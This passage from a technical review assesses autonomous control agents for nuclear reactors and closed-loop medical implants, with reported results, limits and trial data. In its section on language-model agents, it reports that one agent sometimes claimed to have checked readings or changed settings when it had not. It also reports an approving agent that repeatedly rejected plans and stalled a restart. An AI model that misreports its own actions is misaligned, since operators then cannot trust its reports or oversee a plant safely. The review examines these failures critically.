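| Learned policy using trend images | 12,837 s | Stayed within a ±1% band |

The middle row matters most because it shows that learning alone did not solve the problem and that the agent needed information about trends. The written rule is a weak baseline, since it simply diluted whenever reactivity fell below a threshold. Lee and Kim acknowledge that a fuller set of rules could have settled near 8%, but they did not build one. A rule using the same trend information might therefore do as well as the agent and be easier to check.

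Lee and Kim also fed a faulty, periodically stuck reactivity signal to the agent and to the written rule. The agent responded late but in much the same way as before, while under the rule boron and power followed a visibly different course. They list as limitations that they tested a single fault on a single simulator and that the learned policy has no formal safety guarantee. They also report a correlation of 0.9978 between the system's power and a timeline they drew up themselves. Correlation measures whether two curves have a similar shape, so it can be high even when the values differ, as they did at one step where the timeline specified 15% power and the reactor was at 9.45%.

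According to Bae and colleagues, a 2022 study by Lee, Koo, Jang and Kim, *Comparison of deep reinforcement learning and PID controllers for automatic cold shutdown operation*, compared a learned policy that chose among separate actions with conventional controllers for pressure and level. The researchers tuned one version of those controllers by reinforcement learning and another by the Ziegler-Nichols rule, a standard method for choosing a controller's settings. Bae and colleagues object that the study did not consider conflicts between the pressure and level controllers.

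A simple controller tuned by learning deserves more attention than it usually gets, because engineers could check it with the methods they already use for ordinary controllers. In the notation a = f(x; θ), f is a simple, familiar formula, and training only picks a few numbers θ. A neural network is much harder to check because it may have hundreds of thousands of these numbers.

### A language model that writes rod commands

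Each of these agents learned one task on one simulator. In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) tried to build something more reusable from a small language model with 360 million parameters. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, which here is a row of eight numbers: the starting power, the target power, and the position, start time and speed for each of two banks (groups) of control rods.

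The model learned in two stages, first to write plausible rod commands without any power figures, and then to match commands to changes in power. Without the first stage, only 0.3% of its commands brought the power within 5% of the target. The researchers generated the training examples with KOMODO, an open-source reactor simulator, and tested each version of the model on 2,000 new cases.

| Training examples | Within 1% of target | Within 5% of target | Runs that missed by more than 10% |
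|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 36.9% | 771 |
| 10,000 | 26.2% | 83.9% | 89 |
| 100,000 | 92.0% | 97.4% | 0 |

More data clearly helped, and the largest version trained in six hours on one consumer graphics card. But the task is narrower than what "control" usually means. The model writes one command, the simulator runs it, and the researchers check the final power. The model receives no information about the reactor's response, so it cannot correct itself. Lee and colleagues call this "closed-loop", but they explain that they mean running the command in a simulator, not continuous feedback.

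The comparison with PID control needs the same care. The baseline that the paper labels PID came within 5% of the target in 40.7% of cases, and a version with six settings for different kinds of power change did so in 75.8%. Both calculate the control action only once, by multiplying the desired change in power by a fixed number, because KOMODO does not allow feedback during a run. A real PID controller would keep correcting until the error was gone. Lee and colleagues say that the results do not establish an advantage over modern classical control.

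They also infer from the model's choice of rods that it was optimising for success. It moved only the second bank in 76% of cases, although such commands made up 30% of the training examples. When they trained a version on two starting positions and swapped the banks, its use of the first bank alone rose from 18% to 41%, which suggests that it had learned something about which bank has more effect. But the simulator only scored the finished model and gave it no reward during training. The preference could also arise because a model that tends to write its most probable answer overuses whichever pattern is easiest to predict.

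The failures fit poorly with another of their claims, that the model moves both banks at once only when a simpler command would not be enough. The model moved both banks at once 75 times, and those cases account for 52 of its 53 misses of the 5% band. Every medium and large power change succeeded, so those 52 misses must have come from changes of less than 10%, where moving one bank would usually be enough.

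Accuracy also fell when the task varied. The version trained on two starting positions came within 1% of the target in 67.3% of cases from the usual position and 58.4% from the swapped one, where its worst miss was 21.2%. When the timing of the final power measurement varied, the share of cases within 1% fell to 22.4%. On a second, simpler simulator called PyRK, the approach came within 1% in more than 94% of cases, after new training on PyRK with commands of two numbers instead of six. This shows that the training method works on another simulator of a similar reactor, but does not show that a trained model would work on a plant it was not trained on.

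Lee and colleagues say the model handles only single changes of power under normal conditions, with no sensor faults or worn equipment, and cannot provide a measure of confidence in its outputs. They add that it does not cover multi-step procedures such as start-up, and that 2,000 runs cannot rule out rare large errors. For the near term, they suggest using it to propose commands, which an operator or another control system would test in a simulator before approving. The model would be an adviser if an operator approved each command.

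### The PUR-1 demonstration

In July 2026, a learned controller adjusted the power of PUR-1, Purdue University's research reactor. Idaho National Laboratory ran the experiment with Purdue and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and describes it in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). PUR-1 produces only about 10 kilowatts of heat, roughly 1/300,000 of the heat output of a large power reactor.

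The experiment used a real-time link between the laboratory's computers in Idaho, Purdue's reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud system in Virginia. Software calculated how an auxiliary control rod should move and sent the instructions to Purdue. The team began with an automatic "digital control loop" and then added a reinforcement learning model, which used the rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand. The reactor's safety systems could override the software throughout.

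Theos and colleagues, who built the simulator that mirrors PUR-1, describe one way such an arrangement can limit the software's authority. Measurements leave the reactor's control system through a one-way link. Commands go only to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which has its own controller and a small rod made of indium foils in a sealed plastic container. Moving the rod displaces water and slightly changes the chain reaction. The software therefore has no path to the reactor's main control rods. This is probably the auxiliary rod from July, since both are at the same reactor and do the same job, but Idaho National Laboratory does not identify it.

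Theos and colleagues also measured how much the rod affects reactivity. They moved it in small steps while an operator used the reactor's own controls to cancel the effect, and they calculated the change from how fast the neutron count rose or fell. Moving the rod beyond about 30 cm made little further difference. Measurements like these can supply the figure assumed in the earlier auxiliary-rod example.

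The July announcement leaves out most of what an engineer would need to judge the controller. Idaho National Laboratory gives no duration, power range or figure for how closely the power followed its target. It does not compare the learned model with the earlier digital loop, so readers cannot tell whether learning improved anything. It also does not mention how long messages took to travel between the sites, or what the rod would have done if the connection had failed. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) adds no measurements. It describes the learned model as simulating the reactor's physics, whereas the laboratory describes a model running inside the software that simulates the physics.

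The demonstration is good evidence that a learned policy can, from another state, move a rod in a working reactor without displacing the safety systems. It is weak evidence about the policy's ability, because an ordinary control loop can hold a low-power reactor steady with a small rod, and the team's own loop had apparently just done so. The demonstration also leaves out most of what makes start-up hard in a power plant, such as the conflicts between pressure, level and temperature.

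### Use in commercial plants

Commercial plants are much further from this kind of control. Lee and colleagues write that the nuclear industry has systematically kept machine learning away from actuation, the direct movement of equipment. Most work with language models in the field is on classifying documents, summarising regulations or letting staff question a diagnostic tool in ordinary language. Theos and colleagues give two industry examples, neither of which needs access to a plant's controls. The American operator Exelon trained a language model on old incident reports to identify the ways equipment fails, and the French manufacturer Framatome works with the utility EDF on simulators for training operators.

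Better simulator performance alone would not close this gap. Bae and colleagues expect verification and validation to be a major obstacle, because all software in a nuclear plant must go through both and a deep neural network's policy is hard to explain to a reviewer.

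## Agents for abnormal and emergency reactor operation

The start-up and shutdown agents operated a healthy plant with mostly reliable readings and a known target. When something breaks, an agent has to work out what has failed, choose a strategy and carry it out with the equipment that still works, while relying on sensors the same fault may have damaged. It also has to recognise when the written procedure no longer fits. Researchers have built agents for parts of this work, again in simulators, and most of their tests cover only one or two faults.

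### Diagnosis and procedures

*Resilient Autonomous Operation for SMR Abnormal Conditions* (Kim and Kim, 2026) attributes 157 of the 183 unplanned shutdowns in Korean plants since 2000 to abnormal situations. The APR1400, a large Korean reactor design, has more than 80 abnormal procedures, each covering several types of event, and operators have to find the right one from the pattern of alarms. Faults can also coincide, and 80 procedures make 3,160 possible pairs, too many for anyone to write and rehearse a response to each.

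Korean emergency procedures allow for a failed diagnosis, as Daeil Lee explains in his doctoral thesis, *Development of Autonomous Operation Algorithm using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). After a reactor trip, operators run standard checks and try to identify the accident. If they can, they follow a recovery procedure for that accident. If they cannot, or if that procedure fails to keep the plant's safety functions within limits, they switch to a functional recovery procedure. It guides them in maintaining those functions, such as keeping enough coolant, whatever the cause of the accident. Agent designs tend to follow one of these two approaches.

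Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, list three weaknesses of learned diagnosis: unpredictable behaviour on events outside the training data, sensitivity to faulty instruments, and differences between simulator data and real plant data. Instruments can fail in a serious accident, as at Fukushima Daiichi, where operators lost most of their instrumentation and some of what remained gave false readings.

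### A loss-of-coolant accident

Suppose a pipe breaks in the coolant loop of the 3,000 MW reactor used in the earlier decay heat example, and the break is small enough that the pressure falls steadily. The pressuriser's heaters cannot maintain the pressure, so the protection system trips the reactor. As the pressure falls further, the protection system starts the high-pressure injection pumps, closes valves in pipes that pass through the containment (the sealed building around the reactor) and starts the auxiliary feedwater pumps. Most of this would be under way within about a minute of the trip, with no operator involved. By then, the decay heat would be about 81 MW, according to the Borst-Wheeler formula.

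The remaining work is slower. In Daeil Lee's example, the plant settles at about 260 °C and 80 kg/cm² after the trip, and must reach 170 °C and 29.5 kg/cm² before the normal shutdown cooling system can take over. The coolant may cool by no more than 55 °C an hour, so the cooldown takes at least an hour and 38 minutes. Operators release steam from the steam generators to lower the temperature and spray water into the pressuriser to lower the pressure. Temperature and pressure have to fall together. Water at 260 °C boils if the pressure drops below about 47 bar, and steam cools the fuel poorly. If the pressure stays high while the metal gets cold, it can overstress the reactor vessel. Operators must also decide when to stop the coolant pumps and when they can safely reduce the injection.

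Those decisions depend on the diagnosis, and three accidents look alike at first because each lowers the pressure and water level in the pressuriser.

| Accident | Distinguishing signs | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of coolant into the containment | Pressure, humidity and radiation rise in the containment | Keep injecting water and cool through the steam generators |
| Steam generator tube rupture | Radioactivity appears in the steam, and the water level rises in one steam generator | Isolate that steam generator, then lower the coolant pressure until the leak stops |
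| Steam line break | The coolant cools quickly, and pressure falls in one steam generator | Isolate that steam generator, and reduce injection once the coolant level has recovered |

If an operator or agent mistakes the broken pipe for a steam line break, they will eventually reduce injection, as the procedure for a steam line break requires, while the real leak continues. An hour after the trip, decay heat can still boil off about 50 tonnes of water an hour, so the core may uncover and overheat. The operator or agent could follow every step of the procedure correctly and still make the accident worse. Treating a tube rupture as a loss of coolant into the containment leads to the opposite problem, too much injection. The continued injection pushes radioactive water through the broken tube into the steam system, from which it can escape to the atmosphere.

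The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 followed a similar course. A relief valve on the pressuriser stuck open and let coolant escape, but the water level in the pressuriser rose. The operators concluded that the system held too much water and cut back the emergency injection, and about half the core melted.

A wrong diagnosis does less damage if something checks whether the plant then responds as expected. Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, make this check a separate function of their Nearly Autonomous Management and Control system. In the example, the system diagnoses a broken steam line, so isolating that line should stop the loss of pressure. If the pressure kept falling and radiation rose in the containment, the system would have grounds to discard the diagnosis.

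### An agent built around safety functions

In *Conceptual design of autonomous emergency operation system for nuclear power plants*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020) outlined software that could control a whole plant in an emergency with less operator involvement. They proposed a modular architecture and a prototype that combined their group's earlier programs, including an accident diagnosis algorithm, a safety function monitor and the deep-learning algorithm from Lee and Kim's 2018 *Autonomous Algorithm for Safety Systems of the Nuclear Power Plant*. Daeil Lee's thesis, which Jonghyun Kim supervised, develops the control side of this programme for one task, cooling and depressurising the reactor after a loss-of-coolant accident.

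Daeil Lee's thesis begins with the nine safety functions in the functional recovery procedures, which include controlling the chain reaction, keeping enough coolant in the loop, removing heat from the core and isolating the containment. It then builds a four-level hierarchy. The top level is the purpose, which is to prevent core damage by reducing pressure and temperature. The second level holds the physical quantities that have to stay within limits, and the third holds the processes that change them, such as supplying coolant. The lowest level holds the pumps, valves and heaters. Each level shows how to achieve the one above it, so reading upward from a component shows why it matters.

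The recovery procedures supply the success criteria:

- The pressure must fall below 29.5 kg/cm², and pressure and temperature must stay within a permitted region on the way.
- The pressuriser must stay between 20% and 76% full.
- The coolant must cool to 170 °C at no more than 55 °C an hour. (The thesis's table prints this rate as a minimum, evidently by mistake.)
- The steam generators must stay below 88.2 kg/cm², with a water level between 6% and 50% on the narrow-range gauge.

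As in the start-up designs, written rules handle the steps with clear triggers. One rule switches off the coolant pumps when the pressure falls below 97 kg/cm². A soft actor-critic agent handles the steps for which the procedure gives a goal but no valve position. It adjusts the pressuriser spray, auxiliary feedwater and steam release valves, and turns the safety injection pump and valve on or off. The 17 inputs to its policy network are five plant measurements and the states of 12 components. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and only about 6,000 parameters.

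The agent's reward each second depends on how far the coolant temperature is from a target that starts at 260 °C and falls at the permitted rate, and on how far the pressure is from 29.5 kg/cm². The reward is zero when both match their targets and negative otherwise. A scheme like this needs a separate penalty for leaving the permitted region, because leaving ends the run and so stops the negative rewards. The start-up agent of Bae, Kim and Lee instead had an incentive to prolong the run, because it earned a small reward for every extra minute.

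The reward also leaves out several of the success criteria. It depends only on temperature, pressure and time, so the agent gets no reward for keeping the pressuriser or steam generators at the right level. The written rules may help maintain these levels, but the thesis does not test the rules separately.

Daeil Lee trained the agent for more than 800 runs on the compact nuclear simulator that Bae, Kim and Lee also used. In a test on a loss-of-coolant accident, the agent brought the plant to the conditions for shutdown cooling within the pressure, temperature and cooling-rate limits. Daeil Lee gives no break size, number of test runs or failure rate. The result shows that the agent can complete the task, but is little evidence of how often it would.

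The thesis does not compare its agent with operators or existing automation in the emergency, although it includes a comparison for a start-up task. In that task, ordinary controllers tuned by reinforcement learning held the pressure with an average error of 0.18 kg/cm², against 0.28 for the neural network policy and 0.32 for controllers tuned by a standard rule. A baseline for the emergency might have been just as informative, since a simple controller can also follow a falling temperature target.

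The design still depends partly on diagnosis, despite its functional approach. The agent trained only for a loss of coolant, so someone has to identify that accident before switching it on. It receives only one steam generator pressure reading and one level reading, so it could not detect that a single steam generator had failed. It has no radiation or containment readings. If an operator activated it during a tube rupture, it might keep releasing steam from the damaged steam generator while meeting its pressure and temperature targets.

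This agent's authority over safety injection is a larger change from normal operation. The start-up agents had a protection system as a backup, while this one takes over after the protection system has acted and can stop the injection that system started. Operators have the same power because too much injection can also cause trouble, but a bad command is harder to contain when it stops a safeguard.

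### Tree search and teams of agents

A trained policy produces an action without showing the alternatives it evaluated. *NPP Emergency Response Planning Utilizing Tree Search Algorithm and Deep Learning Models* (Bae, Jung and Lee, 2023) proposes a tree search that compares whole sequences of responses. Each branching point in the tree is a predicted plant state, and each branch is a possible response. Ten possible responses at each of six steps would give a million sequences, too many to try one by one. One neural network therefore suggests which responses to examine, and another estimates how promising each state is. A third predicts how the plant's measurements would change, which is much faster than a full physics calculation.

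This could produce a response to a combination of faults that no procedure covers, and a reviewer could inspect the rejected branches. However, the plan depends on the predictor's accuracy, and because the search picks the branch with the best forecast, it tends to select branches whose forecasts are too optimistic. Bae, Jung and Lee say they tested the method on the compact nuclear simulator and its emergency procedures, but they report no figures, so the size of this problem is unknown.

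Kim and Kim go further in avoiding diagnosis. Their framework for a small modular reactor divides the plant into functions, each with its own agent and a formula that shows whether the function has degraded. For a steam generator, the difference between the water flowing in and the steam flowing out must stay within a tolerance they set at 3%. Higher-level agents set targets and lower-level agents move equipment to meet them, so the system tries to restore the degraded function without first identifying the fault.

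The full design has 22 agents, and six are active so far, all in the steam generation subsystem. One manager agent sets targets for five worker agents, which control valves and a pump. The simulator becomes unstable when run faster than about twice real time, so Kim and Kim ran ten copies in parallel to collect about 230,000 training steps. They varied the severity and speed of two faults, a weakened feedwater pump and a ruptured heat exchanger tube.

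The paper's results are preliminary and qualitative. When one feedwater pump weakened, an agent started another pump, and the flows returned towards normal. When the heat exchanger tube ruptured, an agent opened a bypass valve, and the feedwater flow began to stabilise. Kim and Kim give no success rate and call the work a proof of concept.

The test is also an easy one for recovery without diagnosis. The worker that responds to these faults controls only two devices, the second feedwater pump and the bypass valve on the second heat exchanger. The two faults are in the first pump and the second heat exchanger, so each fault has one obvious remedy among the worker's four possible actions. A better test would use faults with similar symptoms that need different remedies, like the three accidents in the table.

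### Advisers and language models

Some systems diagnose and recommend but leave every action to the operator. Cho and Lee's module shows several possible diagnoses with a confidence level for each. It also shows the measurements that support each diagnosis, how well the plant matches the conditions for starting a given procedure, and how much time remains before a trip. An operator who sees that two diagnoses have similar confidence levels has a reason to look for the reading that distinguishes them. The paper describes how the display was designed and built but does not test whether it helps operators diagnose faults better.

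Idaho National Laboratory built an operator support system into a simulator of a commercial plant and ran two studies with three licensed crews. The system works with PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory, and is meant to help operators detect faults earlier. Nuclear Engineering International describes a version of PRO-AID in which a language model explains the diagnosis. Operators can check a proposed fault by working out whether it would produce the symptoms they see. Keeping the diagnosis in a separate program is a sensible precaution, since a fluent explanation does not make the diagnosis correct.

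Other language model systems act as well as advise. Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025) present the agent in *Large language model agent for nuclear reactor operation assistance* as an aid to operators, but it can also execute commands in the simulator. They tested it on an abnormal boron concentration, where it used a predictive model and reference documents, and on writing a new procedure modelled on an existing manual.

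In a related conference paper from the same institute, *LLM-Based Integrated Control Agent System for Nuclear Reactor*, Lee, Kim and Yu (2025) connected a language model to a separate diagnostic network trained on 62 measurements and 11 scenarios. They simulated a steam line break and told the system to diagnose the reactor and begin a cooldown if it expected a shutdown. The system detected the fault and attempted the cooldown, but the cooldown failed because of limits in the simulator. In a separate test of whether it could follow a procedure, the language model sometimes reported checking readings or changing settings when it had not. In an emergency, a false report that a valve is closed could mislead the crew as badly as a faulty sensor.

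The diagnostic network correctly recognised a healthy plant 98.42% of the time. If it ran once a minute in a real plant with the same accuracy, it would wrongly report a fault about 23 times a day. Korean plants together have had about seven unplanned trips a year since 2000. Not every real fault leads to a trip, but most of the network's alarms would probably still be false. Requiring several diagnoses in a row to agree could reduce false alarms, but it would delay the detection of real faults somewhat.

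Han, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Development of an Autonomous Reactor Operation LLM Agent for Real-Time Detection*, built a system that monitors for problems by itself and proposes a plan, but waits for approval before responding to an alarm. It succeeded in all ten runs of each of two scenarios, one with a control rod slightly too far in and one with reactor power at 102%. In both, the operator created the condition by hand and a fixed threshold detected it. In the first scenario, the system corrected the problem by withdrawing the rod. The test did not require it to determine why the rod had moved, but in a real plant the rod might have gone in to reduce power for a good reason. The system could also delay or miss a second alarm while dealing with the first.

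Longer tasks are harder. *Empirical Evaluation of Single-Agent and Multi-Agent LLM Systems for Nuclear Reactor Control* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on taking a simulated reactor through a trip and restart, a sequence of 26 steps and 66 actions. A single model had an average completion rate of 66.12% over 100 trials. A team of three, in which one model approved plans before another carried them out, reached 78.46%. The paper defines the rate as the percentage of successful completions, which would be a whole number over 100 trials, so the rate probably includes partial credit.

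The single model often failed because it lost track of restrictions it had read earlier. The team more often got stuck because the approving model kept rejecting plans. Getting stuck may be the better way to fail during a restart, but in a loss-of-coolant accident the core would keep producing decay heat in the meantime. Both versions used GPT-4o from August 2024, so newer models may do considerably better.

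Software around the model can also block some errors. *A Traceable AI-Agent Operation Framework Using Graph-Based Procedures* (Park, McComb and colleagues, 2026) converts a written procedure into a network of steps, conditions and equipment. The language model chooses from the actions listed for the current step, and a separate program checks that the action is of an allowed type and that the simulator can carry it out. It records both accepted and rejected attempts. It does not yet check whether an action suits the purpose of the step, so an allowed action taken for the wrong reason would still pass.

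### The case for and against acting in an emergency

People who favour agents here point to time pressure and human error. Kang and Lee note in *The Conceptual Design of Integrated Emergency Operating Procedures with Hierarchical Structure* that operators' mistakes in an emergency can lead to severe accidents. Staffing adds to the concern, since some small modular reactor concepts make three operators responsible for as many as twelve reactors.

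Time pressure is only a limited argument for using agents. In the loss-of-coolant example, conventional protection equipment handles the first minute, and the cooldown that an agent would take over lasts more than an hour and a half. Speed matters more in abnormal events before a trip, where a quick response can keep the plant running. But if the crew responds too slowly, the plant usually shuts down safely, so much of the benefit of a faster response is economic.

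Human error is a better argument, though its strength depends on the error. Cho and Lee list missed alarms, confused causes, misjudged time and omitted steps among the mistakes operators may make. Ordinary software can track steps and count down time without controlling anything. In the example, the most dangerous of these mistakes is confusing one cause with another, and learned systems can make it too.

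The main argument against agents is that serious accidents are rare, so designers have to rely on simulators for the conditions in which real data would be most useful for finding the simulators' errors. This objection is weaker because human crews also practise most accidents only in simulators. But crews can use information that their training didn't cover, such as an unusual noise or a colleague's report from the pump room, which is unavailable to a policy with 17 inputs.

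*NuHF Claw* (2026), which proposes an AI assistant for nuclear control rooms, argues that giving an agent unconstrained authority to act violates defence in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection. This objection is convincing for an agent that can turn off safety injection at will, but weaker for one that can only start a spare feedwater pump while the protection system stands ready. The case for letting agents act is therefore stronger in abnormal events, with a short list of permitted actions, than in emergencies. For emergencies, the published tests support further work on agents that advise operators, but not letting agents control safety equipment. A stronger case would need trials on accidents that the agent's designers did not choose, with licensed crews facing the same accidents on the same simulator.

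## Implanted devices that choose their own therapy

Most reactor agents have acted only in simulators, but implants treat patients every day. A pacemaker applies its rule at every heartbeat, about 86,000 times a day at 60 beats a minute.

### How a pacemaker times a heartbeat

In the two-lead pacemaker that Jiang and colleagues modelled, the rule is a set of timers with typical clinical values:

- The lower rate interval, 1,000 milliseconds (ms), is the longest time the device allows between two ventricular beats.
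- The atrioventricular interval, 150 ms, is the longest time it allows between an atrial beat and the ventricular beat that should follow.
- The upper rate interval, 400 ms, is the shortest time it leaves between a ventricular beat and its own next ventricular pulse.
- Refractory periods follow each ventricular beat. For 100 ms the device does not treat an atrial signal as a beat, and for 150 ms it disregards further ventricular signals.

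If the device senses nothing after a ventricular beat, it must pace the atrium 850 ms after that beat, which is 150 ms before the 1,000 ms lower rate interval ends. If the ventricle still does not respond, the device paces it at 1,000 ms. The table shows how other signals change the outcome.

| Sensed after a ventricular beat at 0 ms | What the device does | Next ventricular beat | Equivalent rate |
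|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Paces the atrium at 850 ms, then the ventricle | 1,000 ms | 60 a minute |
| Atrial beat at 700 ms | Paces the ventricle 150 ms later | 850 ms | 71 a minute |
| Atrial beat at 700 ms, ventricular beat at 820 ms | Nothing | 820 ms | 73 a minute |
| Atrial signal at 80 ms | Records it but starts no timer, then paces as in the first row | 1,000 ms | 60 a minute |
| Atrial beat at 200 ms | Holds the pulse due at 350 ms until the upper rate interval ends | 400 ms | 150 a minute |

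The signal at 80 ms may be noise or an echo of the ventricular beat. Without the refractory period, this signal would start the 150 ms timer, and the device would pace the ventricle as soon as the upper rate interval allowed. One stray signal after each beat could then drive the heart at 150 beats a minute.

A pacemaker can also cause trouble while following its timers exactly. In supraventricular tachycardia, the atria beat too fast, but the heart conducts only some of the beats to the ventricles, so they keep a normal rate. The pacemaker can also trigger ventricular beats in response to the atrial beats that the heart blocks. Suppose the atria beat every 320 ms and the heart conducts every third beat, which gives about 62 ventricular beats a minute. With the settings above, the pacemaker would respond to two of every three atrial beats and double the ventricular rate to about 125.

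Manufacturers deal with this by adding another rule. In the Boston Scientific version that Jiang and colleagues model, a counter goes up when the interval between atrial beats is shorter than 350 ms and down when it is longer. Once the counter reaches eight, the device monitors eight more ventricular beats. If the counter is still above zero, the device switches mode. It stops following the atria and paces the ventricle only when it is too slow. In the example, this would take about six seconds. The timers alone are automatic control, while mode switching adds a narrow choice of strategy that is also governed by a written rule.

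### How a defibrillator classifies a rhythm

A defibrillator has a harder decision, because it has to work out what kind of fast rhythm the heart is in. Manufacturers' designs differ, but most follow a similar sequence:

1. The device measures the time between ventricular beats and assigns each interval to a rate zone that a clinician has set. A zone that starts at 200 beats a minute covers intervals of 300 ms or less.
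2. It waits until enough recent intervals fall in the zone, such as 30 of the last 40, or until the rhythm has lasted a set number of seconds.
3. In the slower zones, it runs further tests to separate a dangerous ventricular rhythm from one that began harmlessly in the atria. It may check whether the rate jumped suddenly, whether the beats are regular, whether the atria are beating as fast as the ventricles, and whether the shape of the signal matches a stored normal beat.
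4. It delivers the therapy set for that zone, measures again, and moves to a stronger therapy if the rhythm continues.

The device can deliver therapy that isn't needed. Exercise can raise a healthy heart's rate into a treatment zone, and so can an atrial rhythm that passes quickly to the ventricles. Electrical noise from a broken wire can look like fibrillation. The device can also miss a rhythm that needs treatment, either because the rhythm is slower than the lowest zone or because the signals in fibrillation are too weak for the device to count.

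The rate limit and the waiting time affect both unnecessary treatment and missed treatment. Suppose the heart beats at 180 beats per minute for ten seconds. The device may treat this rhythm if the limit is 170 and the wait is 2.5 seconds, but it will not if the limit is 200. Treatment is a mistake if the patient is running for a bus, but withholding it may be a mistake if the rhythm is ventricular and does not stop.

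For many years, clinicians mostly set defibrillators to treat early because they reasonably considered missing a dangerous rhythm worse than treating unnecessarily. Moss and colleagues tested this practice in the MADIT-RIT trial, reported in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients at high risk of a dangerous rhythm, but with no history of one, to one of three ways of programming the device and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

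| Programming | When the device treats | Patients with needless therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | From 170 a minute after 2.5 s; from 200 after 1 s | 20% | 34 of 514 |
| High-rate | From 200 a minute after 2.5 s | 4% | 16 of 500 |
| Delayed | From 170 a minute after 60 s; from 200 after 12 s; from 250 after 2.5 s | 5% | 21 of 486 |

Needless therapy here includes both shocks and bursts of rapid pacing, and most of it was pacing. The large reduction is not surprising, since both new settings treat fewer rhythms. Unexpectedly, fewer patients also died. The risk of death was 55% lower under high-rate programming than under conventional programming, and 44% lower under delayed programming, although the latter difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

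Only 71 patients died, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The trial did not establish its cause, though needless therapy may itself have done harm. Justified therapy was given to 22% of patients with conventional programming, compared with 9% and 6% with the other two settings, yet rates of fainting did not differ significantly. Many of the ventricular rhythms that conventional programming treated would apparently have stopped on their own. Counting "correct" treatments would therefore have made the conventional settings look better than they were.

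Practice has since moved towards treating later. For patients like those in the trial, a 2015 consensus statement by four heart rhythm societies recommends that the lowest treatment zone start between 185 and 200 beats a minute and that the device wait at least 6 to 12 seconds or 30 intervals before treating. Doctors later reported that some devices with high rate limits and long waits had failed to treat ventricular fibrillation, partly because manufacturers count intervals differently. The same setting may therefore be safe in one design but not in another, and a 2019 update added settings for each manufacturer's devices.

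### Responsive stimulation for epilepsy and pain

Responsive stimulation for epilepsy, like a defibrillator, detects an event and interrupts it. The RNS System, made by the American company NeuroPace, sits in the skull and records the brain's electrical activity through wires placed where the patient's seizures begin. It responds to changes in the size, rhythm or overall variation of the signal with short bursts of pulses. A physician chooses which patterns the device should detect, sets the current, and limits how many treatments it can give in a day. The patient cannot change these settings, but can suspend stimulation by holding a magnet over the device.

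In the main trial, which Morrell reported in 2011, surgeons implanted the device in 191 adults whose seizures had not responded to drugs. Over a 12-week blinded period, seizures fell by 37.9% in patients with stimulation on and by 17.3% in those with it off. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the system in November 2013 for adults whose seizures start in no more than two places in the brain. The median reduction reached 75% after nine years of follow-up, but the follow-up had no control group, and patients who benefit are more likely to stay in a study.

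The RNS device typically stimulates hundreds of times a day or more, even in patients who have only a few seizures a month. Nearly all of these stimulations therefore respond to activity that the patient would not notice as a seizure. Patients could not tolerate a defibrillator that fired this often, but most cannot feel the RNS pulses, so clinicians can set the detector to be very sensitive.

Closed-loop spinal cord stimulation for chronic pain has no event to detect. Each pulse makes nerve fibres in the spinal cord fire, and the implant's electrodes measure the size of their combined response. The response changes when the patient coughs, breathes or bends, because the cord moves nearer to the electrodes or further away. The device then corrects the next pulse. In simplified form the rule is

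next current = present current + k × (target response − measured response)

where k sets how strongly the device reacts. The clinician sets the target and a maximum current, and the patient can adjust the target within limits.

The Evoke trial, which Mekhail and colleagues reported in 2020, compared this rule with fixed stimulation in 134 patients. Neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them were told which type of stimulation each patient received. After three months, 82% of the closed-loop group and 60% of the fixed group had at least halved their pain without taking more painkillers. The trial is good evidence for the feedback rule because both groups had the same hardware and the rule was the main difference between them. The FDA approved the device, made by Saluda Medical, in 2022 and a closed-loop stimulator from Medtronic in 2024.

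### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

Conventional deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease runs at a constant strength, although symptoms vary through the day as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. Adaptive stimulation is meant to follow these changes using a brain signal. Groups of neurons near the electrode produce rhythms between about 13 and 30 cycles a second, called beta activity, which tend to be stronger when the patient is slow and stiff. Medtronic's system can track any rhythm between 8 and 30 cycles a second.

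The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) describes two rules for this system. The single-threshold rule raises the stimulation when the signal is above a set level and lowers it when the signal is below. The dual-threshold rule can be written as follows, with S for the signal, L and U for the lower and upper thresholds, and A for the strength of stimulation:

- If S > U, increase A.
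- If S < L, decrease A.
- If S lies between L and U, hold A constant.
- In every case, keep A between A_min and A_max.

*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians usually choose the thresholds. If a patient's signal ranges from 1.0 to 2.0 microvolts, they set the lower threshold (L) at 1.2 and the upper threshold (U) at 1.8, or a single threshold at 1.5. The single threshold also reacts faster. In the main trial, it responded to bursts of beta activity lasting more than half a second, while the dual threshold adjusted over minutes to follow the effect of medication.

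The clinician must enter A_min and A_max for each patient before either rule can run. The software accepts values up to 25.5 milliamps, several times what most patients receive, so the protection these limits provide depends on the clinician choosing them well. Patients can also pause the adaptive rule and return to a fixed strength programmed by the clinician.

The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (Bronte-Stewart, Beudel and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 of them went on to use the dual rule at home for a month and 35 the single rule, with many trying both. Participants kept diaries of "good on-time", the hours when their symptoms were under control without troublesome involuntary movements. A rule succeeded for a participant if it reduced good on-time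 by less than two hours a day compared with constant stimulation. By this measure, the dual rule succeeded for 91% and the single rule for 79%.

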